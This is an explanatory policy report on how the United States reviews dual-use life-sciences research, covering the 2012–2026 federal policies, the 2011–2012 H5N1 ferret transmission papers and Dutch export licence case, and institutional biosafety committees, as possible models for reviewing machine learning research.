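# Adapting life-sciences dual-use research review to machine learning

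## What is dual-use research of concern, and how does the United States review it?

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate life-sciences research whose results someone could apply fairly directly to cause serious and widespread harm. A standard example is an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily between mammals. The results can help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in the wild, but they can also help someone make one. Since 2012 the United States has required review of some of this research, mainly through conditions on federal grants. The researchers, a committee at their institution and the funding agency all take part in the review. The government has rewritten the rules several times, most recently in July 2026. The rules are one of the few worked-out precedents for reviewing machine learning papers for possible misuse.

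### From "dual use" to "of concern"

In trade law, "dual-use" goods have both civilian and military uses. Biologists use the term for knowledge, materials and techniques that are useful in medicine or farming but could also help an attacker. Taken literally, it covers nearly everything biologists do, so a rule requiring review of all dual-use biology would apply to nearly the whole field. For example, vaccine manufacturers and weapons makers both have to grow large amounts of virus. Doctors need to know which mutations let a bacterium survive an antibiotic, but the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to create an untreatable strain.

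Some experiments still seem more dangerous than others. In 2001 researchers reported a strain of mousepox that could overcome vaccines and existing immunity. This raised fears that terrorists might alter human smallpox in the same way, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, asked a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink how to reduce such risks without choking off useful science. The committee's report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), is usually called the Fink report. In it the committee named seven "experiments of concern", those that would:

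- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- give a microbe resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen easier to transmit;
- change the range of hosts that a pathogen infects;
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

A researcher can compare a planned experiment with such a list without guessing strangers' intentions. But ordinary microbiology experiments often match the list. For example, virologists routinely adapt human viruses to grow in mice, which changes the viruses' host range.

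The Fink committee also proposed a federal advisory board, and the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004. The board has up to 25 voting members from fields that include microbiology, law enforcement and scientific publishing, according to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*. In 2007 the NSABB published a proposed framework for oversight. The board revised the seven categories and added a general definition to separate the small class "of concern" from the rest of dual-use biology.

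The government adopted that definition in 2012 with a few changes. The *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, published by the federal health department's preparedness office (ASPR), defines DURC as life-sciences research that can be "reasonably anticipated", based on what scientists understand at the time, to produce knowledge, products or techniques that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat with broad potential consequences". The threat may be to public health and safety, crops and other plants, animals, the environment, materiel (food, water, equipment and supplies) or national security.

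Several words narrow this definition. "Reasonably anticipated" limits reviewers to results they can foresee. "Directly" leaves out findings that an attacker could use only after much more research. The NSABB had written of "a threat", which the government changed to a significant threat with broad consequences. None of these terms has a numerical threshold, so whoever applies them has to use judgment.

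### The 2012 and 2014 policies

The first policy came out on 29 March 2012, during a dispute over whether journals should print two papers on H5N1 bird flu. It required federal agencies to review the research they funded or conducted and identify any DURC. A second policy, released in September 2014 and effective a year later, gave similar duties to the institutions where the work took place. In its *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy reasoned that institutions know best what goes on in their own laboratories.

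Both policies had the same scope, and a project had to meet three tests in turn.

1. **The agent.** The work had to involve one of 15 listed agents and toxins. Among them were the Ebola and Marburg viruses, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, the smallpox viruses, highly pathogenic bird flu and botulinum toxin. Certain weakened strains did not count. Any quantity of botulinum toxin did.
2. **The effect.** The researchers had to produce, aim for or reasonably anticipate at least one of seven effects. These were making the agent more harmful; disrupting immunity or a vaccine; conferring resistance to treatment or helping the agent evade detection; making it more stable, transmissible or easy to spread; changing its host range; making a host population more susceptible; and recreating an extinct agent.
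3. **The definition.** The results had to be open to direct misapplication with the broad consequences described above.

A laboratory studying how the plague bacterium digests sugar meets the first test but not the second. If the same laboratory makes the bacterium resistant to a drug, it meets both, and reviewers must then judge how much that would help an attacker. Their answer might depend on whether doctors rely on the drug to treat plague. The policies did not cover an equally worrying experiment on an unlisted virus. An institution could review it voluntarily, but without federal oversight. NIH officials told GAO that from December 2017 to June 2024 the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved the listed agents.

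Under the 2014 policy, the principal investigator (PI), the researcher who leads the project, referred any work with a listed agent to the institutional review entity (IRE), along with a first assessment of the seven effects. The government's original draft had left that assessment to the IRE alone. Most commenters on this point wanted the PI involved, while four objected that the judgment was subjective and that PIs lacked the expertise for it. The Office of Science and Technology Policy adopted the majority's view.

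The IRE had at least five members. An institution could create a new body to serve as the IRE or use its institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which already reviewed work with recombinant nucleic acids. The IRE checked the PI's assessment and then decided whether the project met the definition of DURC. Within 30 days of that review, the institution told the funding agency about every project that met the first two tests, whether or not the IRE had found it to be DURC.

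If the IRE found DURC, the institution had 90 days from the finding to send the funder a draft risk mitigation plan, and the funder had 60 days to finalize and approve it. The work had to wait for that approval. A plan could change the design of the experiment, add security measures or restrict how the team communicated its results. The IRE reviewed each plan at least once a year.

This review had to be complete before the research began, but not before the institution applied for funding. The science office had considered earlier review but dropped the idea after eight commenters pointed out that institutions submit more proposals than agencies fund. Much of the reviewing effort would have gone into projects that never happened.

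In 2017 the government added a separate review for the experiments most likely to start a pandemic, those that make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or virulent. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reviewed these itself before any funding decision. GAO found that NIH referred only four projects for this review between 2018 and July 2025. Researchers changed three to make them acceptable, and HHS did not fund the fourth.

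### The 2024 policy, and what happened to it

In May 2024 the White House science office issued a policy to merge these tracks from 6 May 2025. It had two categories. Category 1 was DURC, with a list of nine experimental outcomes replacing the earlier seven effects. Category 2 was research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and it succeeded the 2017 track.

The list of Category 1 agents grew a great deal. According to NIH's notice on applying the policy (NIH, 2025), it covers all "select agents", the pathogens and toxins whose possession federal regulations already control. It also covers all agents in Risk Group 4 and most in Risk Group 3, the top two levels of NIH's own scale of danger. In *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*, West and Bohn (2025) warned research administrators to expect many more projects to need initial evaluation, including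 previously exempt work with small amounts of toxin.

The procedure was similar to the old one. Principal investigators would assess their work at the proposal stage and throughout the project. When NIH was seriously considering an application, it would ask for the institutional review entity's decision on the category, an assessment of risks and benefits and, where needed, a mitigation plan. Category 2 projects would also go to HHS. Grant holders would report once a year on Category 1 work and twice a year on Category 2.

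Almost none of this took effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before the start date, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). The order gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. It also directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" (DGOF) in countries of concern such as China, and called for guidance on suspending such research in the United States until a new policy was ready. The order defined DGOF by seven outcomes that closely follow the seven effects listed in the older policies.

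Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) withdrew the agency's plans for the 2024 policy, now called "proposed", and stopped new applications for DGOF research. In June, NIH suspended existing projects. An excerpt on the University of Maine's *Research Compliance* page shows that NIH also gave all grant holders until 30 June to search their portfolios for DGOF work that the agency had missed.

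The rules that governed ordinary DURC over the following 14 months are less clear. By 9 May, NIH was the only federal agency that had told institutions what to do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Universities interpreted the situation in opposite ways. Murray and Slupianek (2025) told Temple University staff in *New DURC Policy Upgrade* that the order had paused the rollout. The University of Michigan, in *New Federal Policy on Research with Pathogens and Biological Toxins* (2025), told researchers to keep following the 2024 policy while they waited for guidance. UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026), approved in January, gives the University of North Texas committee a broad remit that includes DURC, enhanced pandemic pathogens and gain-of-function research.

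Most reviews probably still followed the 2012 and 2014 policies, even though the 2024 policy meant to supersede them seems to have been formally in effect. GAO's audit, published in early 2026, still described institutions as reviewing DURC under the older policies, with the list of 15 agents. HHS also told the auditors that all DGOF research would stay suspended until the government revised or replaced the 2024 policy. No federal agency seems to have explained this clearly to the people who had to comply.

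### The 2026 policy

The 120 days ended in early September 2025, but the United States Government (2026) did not issue the replacement, its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, until 20 July 2026. The new policy replaces the 2024 policy and the oversight set out in 2012, 2014 and 2017. The separate regulations on select agents remain in force.

The new policy no longer has DURC as a category. Its two main categories are DGOF and "international research of concern", and the second depends largely on where the work happens and who does it. Work on a biological agent counts as DGOF if it aims at, causes or carries a "substantial risk" of causing one of seven outcomes, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are nearly the same as those in the 2012 policy. Agents are no longer limited to a list, and any microorganism, infectious material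 or biological toxin that can cause harm now counts.

The last test has changed too. Reviewers used to ask whether someone could directly misapply the results. They now ask how bad the consequences of the research could be, including those of an accidental release or a deliberate attack. The definition of negative consequences still includes an "information hazard", but dangerous information is no longer the test's main focus.

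The consequences for a project also differ. Under the older policies, if an IRE found DURC, the work could proceed under a mitigation plan. By contrast, federal agencies may not fund DGOF. After review, they may fund "potential DGOF", which is research that could possibly lead to one of the seven outcomes. The mitigation plan for such a project has to ensure that the work never becomes DGOF.

An application now goes through these steps:

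1. **The PI attests.** Before applying for federal money, the PI decides whether the project is DGOF, potential DGOF or neither, and confirms the answer in writing.
2. **The IRE analyses.** If the project may qualify, the PI and the IRE complete a first analysis of risks and benefits before they submit the proposal. The IRE needs at least five members with enough life-science expertise to review such work, and none may have a conflict of interest. The policy encourages institutions to add members of the local community and the IBC.
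3. **The institution certifies.** An official called the institutional contact for DGOF certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate and truthful.
4. **The funder checks.** The agency reviews the attestations of proposals that it may fund and looks for risky work that the PI and the institution missed. For potential DGOF it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a mitigation plan.
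5. **The ITPRB recommends.** A single independent third-party review body (ITPRB) for the whole government studies these papers and advises the funder, within 90 days where practicable. Emergencies and matters critical to national security can get an answer in 30. The funder makes the decision.

Despite its name, the ITPRB was set up by the federal funding agencies and includes both officials and outside experts. It may audit up to a quarter of each year's negative attestations, in which a PI said that the policy did not apply. Once a project is funded, the IRE checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan. If the work starts to look like DGOF, the PI must stop at once and tell the IRE, the institutional contact and the funder within 24 hours. An institution can lose its federal life-sciences funding for up to five years for violations. Purely computational research lies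 outside the prohibition unless an entity of concern takes part.

| | 2012 and 2014 policies | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main categories | DURC | Category 1 (DURC); Category 2 (pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential) | DGOF and potential DGOF; international research of concern |
| Agents | 15 listed agents and toxins | For Category 1, all select agents, all of Risk Group 4 and most of Risk Group 3 | Any harmful biological agent or toxin |
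| Outcomes | Seven | Nine for Category 1 | Seven |
| Last test | Direct misapplication with broad consequences | Similar for Category 1; pandemic threat for Category 2 | Significant negative societal consequences |
| Who judges | IRE, then funder | IRE, then funder; also HHS for Category 2 | PI and IRE, then funder and ITPRB |
| If the project meets the definition | It proceeds under a mitigation plan | It proceeds if the funder approves | No federal funding for DGOF; potential DGOF needs ITPRB review |
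| Status | In use until July 2026 | NIH dropped it in May 2025 | Current, though the DGOF pause continues until agencies put the new review in place |

Officials and scientists disagree about how clear the policy is. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the preparedness office ASPR, presents it as one clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter control of such experiments, thinks it could prove either too lax or too strict in practice. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, includes his comment and reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. Lipsitch's view is more convincing, at least until agencies explain the policy's terms. A PI has to distinguish a "substantial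 risk" of a forbidden outcome, which rules out funding, from a mere possibility of one, which leads to review, and the government has published no worked examples of the difference.

That explanation was due in autumn 2026. The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October, to set up the ITPRB and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance, though another passage allows 180 days for the guidance, until mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) used the shorter deadline and kept the agency's pause on possible DGOF projects until both the ITPRB and the guidance were in place. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, also gave mid-November as the start. By early December there was no clear public sign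 of either the ITPRB or the final guidance, though one or both may exist without much publicity. Until they are confirmed, the 2026 procedure is best read as an untested design.

### How a machine learning result reaches the public

All of these policies are designed for projects that have a grant and a laboratory and eventually produce a journal article. Machine learning researchers publish faster and in different ways.

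Most results first appear as a preprint, a paper that the researchers post on a public server before peer review. The server's moderators mainly check that the paper is scholarly and in the right subject. Many teams also submit the paper to a conference, where other researchers take a few months to review it, so the reviewers often read a paper that has been public for weeks. Companies may skip the conference and post a technical report on their own website.

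The paper describes the method. The team may also release the code that trains or runs the model, and sometimes the data. A reader with the code still needs enough computing power to repeat the training. One ordinary computer may be enough for a small model, but training the largest general-purpose models, which can do many tasks their developers did not specify in advance, takes a data centre.

Releasing the weights removes that obstacle. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a user who has them has the working model. Anyone can download open weights, and the developer cannot take the copies back. Users can then run the model privately and train it further, which may include training away its safeguards.

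With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and users send requests over the internet. The developer can then refuse some requests, watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. Managed access is stricter because only applicants the developer has vetted get the model, code or data.

A team can make each of these choices separately. It might publish a detailed paper but withhold the weights, or release the weights but reveal little about the training. Releasing open weights gives the public the finished model, whereas a biologist who publishes a paper on an altered virus does not normally send the virus to every reader.

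## What happened when a federal board reviewed the H5N1 papers?

In December 2011 the NSABB advised that two papers on H5N1 bird flu be published without the details that would let a reader repeat the experiments. Board members called this advice unprecedented in the life sciences. Just over three months later the board reversed its advice, and by the end of June 2012 journals had published both papers with their methods. The case is still the best-known attempt to stop dangerous biological information at publication.

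### The two manuscripts

H5N1 rarely infects people and does not pass easily between them, but about 60% of people with known infections had died. Holtcamp (2012) pointed out in *One Study, Two Paths* that this figure may be too high because it leaves out infected people who never saw a doctor. Scientists did not know whether the virus could ever adapt to spread between mammals. Two teams tested this in ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, led the other. Both teams made viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets.

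The US government paid for both studies through the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH. Erasmus worked under an NIH contract in a network of research centres supporting the US plan for a flu pandemic, according to Murdock and Koepsell's *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* (2014).

Neither team seems to have broken any rules. The Rotterdam laboratory had upgraded its containment for the project and had to satisfy both Dutch and US requirements. Fouchier had also sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who helped develop that code, described these checks in an interview in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), and said the trouble began only when Fouchier wanted to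 publish.

Fouchier announced the results at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011 and described one of the experiments as "really, really stupid". The talk caught the attention of counter-terrorism officials in Europe and the United States. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's team submitted its paper to *Nature*. The manuscripts then reached the White House's National Security Staff, who took their concerns to HHS, and HHS asked the NSABB for advice. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who was a member of the board, gave this account of the referral in *H5N1* (2014).

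### The first recommendation

The board and a working group spent hundreds of hours on the manuscripts, all in closed meetings. On 20 December 2011 NIH announced the board's recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that could help someone repeat the work. The board also asked the researchers to explain the public health benefits and their safety measures more fully. HHS agreed and passed these recommendations on to the researchers and editors as non-binding advice. NIH added that the government was working on a way to give the full details to people with a legitimate need for them.

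The board's members explained their reasoning in *Science* on 31 January 2012, in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought the world would benefit from knowing that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, because governments could then prepare. But in their view, most of that benefit came from the basic result, while the methods would help someone make the virus, so they agreed unanimously that the details should stay out of the open literature.

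Withholding the methods would also prevent other scientists from checking the experiments and health officials from knowing which changes to look for in wild viruses. The plan therefore depended on getting the full text to the people who needed it. The journals agreed to cooperate, but *Science* first wanted a "written, transparent plan" from the government for supplying the missing information to responsible scientists who asked for it.

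### The moratorium and the WHO meeting

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and on experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. NIH and other US agencies said they would also observe the pause. The NSABB had discussed a different moratorium, on communicating such results widely. The researchers' pause left open what to do with the two finished papers.

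The pause lasted about a year. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that work could resume in some countries. The original signatories and one more researcher declared the pause over in January 2013 (Epstein, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 2025).

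Meanwhile, the World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. The 22 participants included people directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. WHO asked them for practical answers about who should see the findings and what should happen to the altered viruses. They read both the full and the redacted manuscripts under tight security.

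The participants then considered how redaction would work. Someone would have to decide who qualified for the full version, send it to them securely and make sure they kept it confidential. The group concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, partly because so many national and international laws were involved. It agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, given how urgently health agencies needed the information. The participants preferred full publication, but only after a campaign to explain the research to the public and a review of its safety.

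WHO also had an international agreement to protect. Under the agreement, which its member states adopted in 2011, countries share samples of potential pandemic viruses and receive benefits in return. The two teams had obtained their original samples through an earlier WHO network. Withholding the findings from countries that supply such samples could have damaged the new agreement.

### The second review

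HHS called the NSABB back for a closed session on 29 and 30 March 2012. The members read revised manuscripts, questioned both lead researchers and heard a classified security briefing. They also saw unpublished data on how the virus was spreading and evolving. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

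The split over Fouchier's paper was partly about whether the manuscript described a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The majority thought that it did not appear to, and so would not help an attacker in the near term. They wanted Fouchier to leave out any additional information that would make such a virus possible. The six dissenters thought that the manuscript probably did describe such a virus. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because his team had worked with less virulent strains.

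The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the findings to help health agencies monitor wild viruses and choose vaccines, and feared that other countries would accuse the United States of hiding useful health information. The minority replied that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus in time, and that too much attention to the laboratory mutations might distract officials from more important ones in nature.

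The government released its 2012 policy on dual-use research during the same meeting. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, according to a National Academies timeline.

In February 2013 HHS set seven conditions for funding further experiments of this type with H5N1. One was that the researchers would be able to share their findings widely. This condition avoided the redaction problem in future projects by ruling out funding for work whose results HHS might later want to withhold.

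### Why redaction failed

The NSABB had no legal power over the researchers or the journals. It could advise HHS, which could make a request of them. The journals had good reasons to listen, but their cooperation depended on an access system that did not exist.

Kenneth Berns, a geneticist on the board, told Holtcamp that there was no good international way to send the details to those who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on". Two years later, Berns (2014) added in *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* that no authority was able and willing to decide who should receive the full information. The people who needed it worked in public health and research laboratories in many countries. Each additional recipient would have made the details harder to keep secret, but a short list would have left out some of the officials who needed them.

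Some of the information was also already known, because Fouchier had told colleagues in Malta about the results before the board saw the paper. He later stopped discussing the disputed details, according to van der Bruggen, but by then other specialists knew what the team had achieved. Participants at the WHO meeting pointed out that the methods were not new, so knowledgeable scientists could work out much of what the journals removed.

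Finally, one of the laboratories was in the Netherlands. The United States could set conditions on its grants but had no power to classify Dutch research. The microbiologist Ronald Atlas told Holtcamp that mandatory controls could not work in such an international field. Fouchier later continued the research with European Union money, according to Murdock and Koepsell.

### The Dutch export licence

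The Dutch government did have legal power over publication, through laws on the export of sensitive goods. European rules on weapons proliferation required a licence to export some kinds of applied research in the life sciences. Many Dutch officials wanted to block the paper altogether, but no law let them do so directly. A slide presentation on the Dutch debate, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), describes the export licence as the only instrument they thought they had.

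Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence. The ministry warned that this could lead to up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He then applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. Erasmus went to court to challenge the requirement.

The main legal question was whether the study counted as fundamental research, which the rules exempted. Fouchier said it did. Van der Bruggen found this inconsistent, because Fouchier had also described the work as a way to prevent or treat bird flu. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem sided with the government, citing the need to stop the spread of weapons. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would therefore need permits too.

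An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in 2015, on 22 June according to the slides or 15 July according to Arms Control Law. The judges reasoned that Erasmus had applied for a licence and received it, so there was nothing to dispute and the lower court should not have heard the case. They did not decide whether the research was fundamental or whether the government could require a licence for a scientific paper.

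Both questions remain open after that ruling. The Dutch government believed the case had vindicated its approach. Van der Bruggen thought researchers still had to apply for a licence, and that anyone who objected would have to go to court before applying. It was also unclear how the rule applied to conference talks, emails or a paper in a Dutch journal that people abroad could read online.

### Three explanations for the reversal

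#### The board overreacted

The March majority best supports this view. Once the researchers had clarified their results, most members no longer thought the papers would help an attacker in the near term. Kawaoka gave a similar explanation in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, saying that the board had come to better understand the work's public health value. The experiments also used well-known techniques, so withholding the methods may have offered less protection than the board first assumed.

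But the reversal does not prove that the first decision was wrong. The manuscripts had changed, and the members had new data. The board also described its test differently the second time, and the new version was easier for a paper to pass. In January its members wrote that the harm from full publication exceeded the benefits. In March they supported open publication unless misuse posed a significant, near-term risk or the danger was too great for any benefit to justify.

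Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, noted a related weakness in the board's 2007 framework. The board said the framework had informed its decision, but the framework did not explain how to weigh future benefits against future harms. Careful members could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same paper, as they did with Fouchier's.

#### The board gave way under pressure

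Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, made this charge in a letter to NIH that leaked in April 2012. He wrote that officials had designed the March agenda to produce the outcome that occurred, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). Osterholm directed the centre that publishes CIDRAP News. The experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research, so they had a stake in the result. Osterholm also complained that no one from frontline flu surveillance had tested the claimed benefits, and called the security briefing one of the most useless he had ever heard. Ehrlich said the letter raised "very valid points".

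Amy Patterson of NIH rejected the charge that the agency had slanted the meeting's agenda, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Patterson wrote that the board's task was to judge the revised papers, not to reconsider its earlier decision. She said NIH had sent members the draft agenda a week before the meeting and could find no comments from Osterholm. She also said that officials from WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had represented surveillance work, and that many members had found the security briefing helpful.

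There is better evidence that the board had run out of options than that officials set out to change its mind. Berns told Holtcamp that the board reversed itself partly because redaction could not be made to work. By March the realistic choices were to publish the papers in full or not at all, and the board had never wanted to suppress the main finding. The letters do not show that officials intended to change the board's mind, and Osterholm did not accuse them of a sinister motive.

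#### The board was asked too late

Ehrlich made the fullest case for this view. NIH had funded research to find out whether a dangerous virus could become more transmissible, a type of work on the Fink committee's list of experiments of concern. Ehrlich argued that when the researchers designed the work, someone should have noticed this and agreed a plan for communicating any striking results. Instead, with two papers already at the journals, the NSABB had to consider all at once how dangerous the research was, how valuable the results were and how to share them. Ehrlich also thought NIH had a conflict of interest, since an agency naturally wants to publicise work it chose to support.

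Many others agreed that the review came too late. In March 2012 a Republican congressman, Jim Sensenbrenner, asked the White House why the board had considered misuse only after the experiments were over, according to CIDRAP News' *Details of H5N1 study spark queries from congressman, experts* (2012). The board itself wrote that month that reviewers should identify such problems early. Michael Imperiale, one of its founding members, was still calling the publication stage "way too late" at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025).

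Fouchier's team had asked for money to find out whether the experiment could succeed, so a reviewer could have asked what would happen if it did. The reviewer could have done so even though researchers cannot foresee everything and, according to Van der Bruggen, the team was surprised when the experiment succeeded.

This third explanation fits the evidence best, and it does not depend on knowing how dangerous the viruses were or what NIH officials intended. Even if the board was right in December 2011, it had no workable way to share the details with people who needed them while keeping them from people who might misuse them. An earlier review would not have guaranteed a better decision, but the researchers and their funder could have changed the experiment or arranged access to the details before a paper was written.

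### What would be similar in machine learning

Machine learning reviewers would face several of the same problems. Preprints come before outside review, so the information may be public even earlier than it was in the H5N1 case. Many teams also build on shared methods, so a specialist may be able to reconstruct a detail that a team leaves out. The people best able to judge a result often work on similar projects, which creates the conflict of interest that Osterholm described.

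National borders would matter at least as much. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a research funder, pointed out at the National Academies workshop that computational work is easier to move than a biology laboratory. Someone who disliked one country's rules could set up in another.

A decision on one paper may also settle very little. Osterholm's letter revealed that Fouchier had told the March meeting about another result that was not in the manuscript under review, so the laboratory already had material for its next paper while the board was judging this one. A machine learning team that produces several versions of a model in a year would create the same difficulty more often.

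The access problem is partly different for machine learning, because people can use a hosted model without receiving a copy. The NSABB had no equivalent for a written method, since anyone who read the full paper would learn the method. Hosting also doesn't help when the dangerous part of a machine learning paper is its text.

The NSABB had advantages that reviewers of machine learning research would often lack. It had two identifiable papers, each reporting a specific result that worried people. In machine learning, the concern may come from a general method or from many papers that matter only in combination. The board also had time, because *Nature* published its paper more than four months after the board's first recommendation and *Science* more than six months after. Machine learning researchers can post a preprint within days of finishing it.

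The last difference is that machine learning teams can publish without a journal, so a review board may have no editor to ask. In the H5N1 case, both editors were willing to wait, and both teams wanted to publish with them. Berns warned that even in biology, researchers could take a paper from journal to journal until one accepted it unchanged.

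## Are institutional biosafety committees a model for machine learning?

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews risky laboratory work at the university or company that does it, usually before the work begins, so it can question the researchers while they can still change their plans. The NSABB, by contrast, saw the H5N1 manuscripts only after the experiments were over.

Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) date from 1976, when NIH first issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research and required the institutions it funded to set up these committees. Members of Congress later introduced several bills to regulate the research, but none passed, partly because the guidelines seemed to be working, according to *Innovation in biosafety oversight*. By 2025 there were thousands of IBCs, according to NIH.

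### Members, powers and records

The *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* (NIH, 2024) set out the current rules. They do not have the force of regulation, but an institution that takes federal money for recombinant research must follow them in all such research, including projects with other funding.

An IBC has at least five members, who together must understand the technology and be able to judge its risks to public health and the environment. At least two must have no tie to the institution apart from the committee. They represent the surrounding community and might be local health officials or doctors. If a laboratory works at either of the two highest containment levels, the committee must also include a biological safety officer, who inspects laboratories and advises researchers. Members may not review a project they take part in or have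 a direct financial interest in, but they may answer the committee's questions about it.

Much of the review concerns containment. Each of the four biosafety levels combines laboratory practices, equipment and building features. The principal investigator registers an experiment by describing the source of the DNA, the inserted sequences, the host organism, the vector that carries the DNA into it, any protein the team wants to produce and the planned containment. The committee then independently assesses the containment and checks the facilities, procedures and training.

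The approval a project needs depends on the hazard:

- **NIH's director and the IBC** must approve the transfer of drug resistance to a microbe that does not acquire it naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control.
- **NIH's science policy office and the IBC** must approve the cloning of genes for extremely potent toxins.
- **The IBC alone** approves most gene transfer into human volunteers and most genetic modification of disease-causing agents.
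- **Notice to the IBC** is enough for some lower-risk experiments, which can begin at the same time.

Other experiments are exempt. When approval is necessary, the committee can block a project from starting, attach conditions or postpone its decision until the principal investigator supplies more information. It also reviews ongoing work periodically. It may not authorize an experiment that the Guidelines do not explicitly cover until NIH has set the containment requirements.

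Institutions must report serious accidents, illnesses and violations to NIH within 30 days, and some incidents immediately, including any potential exposure at the two highest biosafety levels.

Committees also leave a public record. Since June 2025, institutions have had to post the minutes of new meetings online and keep them there for at least five years. NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* explains that the minutes should give the main points of discussion and the reasons for each decision. Institutions may remove trade secrets and details that would compromise security, but generally not the names of members, principal investigators or biological agents. Members may not cast official votes by email.

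### Accidents and misuse

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) mainly considers whether an organism could infect a worker or escape. Dual-use review, which the institutional review entity (IRE) handles, considers how someone else could misuse the results. The same people sometimes do both reviews, but the questions remain separate. At UNT Health, researchers must report possible dual-use work to both the IBC and a second body.

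The Rotterdam H5N1 laboratory met the containment requirements of two countries. This reduced the chance of a leak, but it did not help anyone decide whether to publish the methods. A machine learning committee that copied only the IBC would not help with publication decisions either.

### How well the committees perform

Nobody seems to know how many accidents IBCs prevent. Success means nothing happens, and institutions often fail to record near misses, as Gillum and Vogel (2026) point out in *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*. Most of the evidence is about staffing and the opinions of people who work in biosafety.

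The staffing figures for institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) are not encouraging. In the national survey reported in *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, 57% of institutions had at least one full-time employee supporting the IBC, compared with 86% for animal research committees and 85% for the boards that protect human volunteers. Even so, most respondents said their IBC reviewed biological hazards beyond what NIH requires.

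For *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (2024), Gillum, Tran and colleagues sent a survey on dual-use oversight to 1,096 people in March and April 2024, drawn from a professional biosafety association and NIH's list of institutional biosafety committee contacts. They received 541 full or partial replies and kept the 520 from people working in the United States. Respondents rated funding and effectiveness from 1 to 5, with 5 the best.

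| | Public institutions | Private non-profit | Private for-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace does research under the DURC policy | 43% | 27% | 18% |
| Workplace also reviews experiments outside that policy | 46% | 52% | 27% |
| Funding for DURC oversight (average rating) | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Policy's effectiveness at reducing risk (average rating) | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

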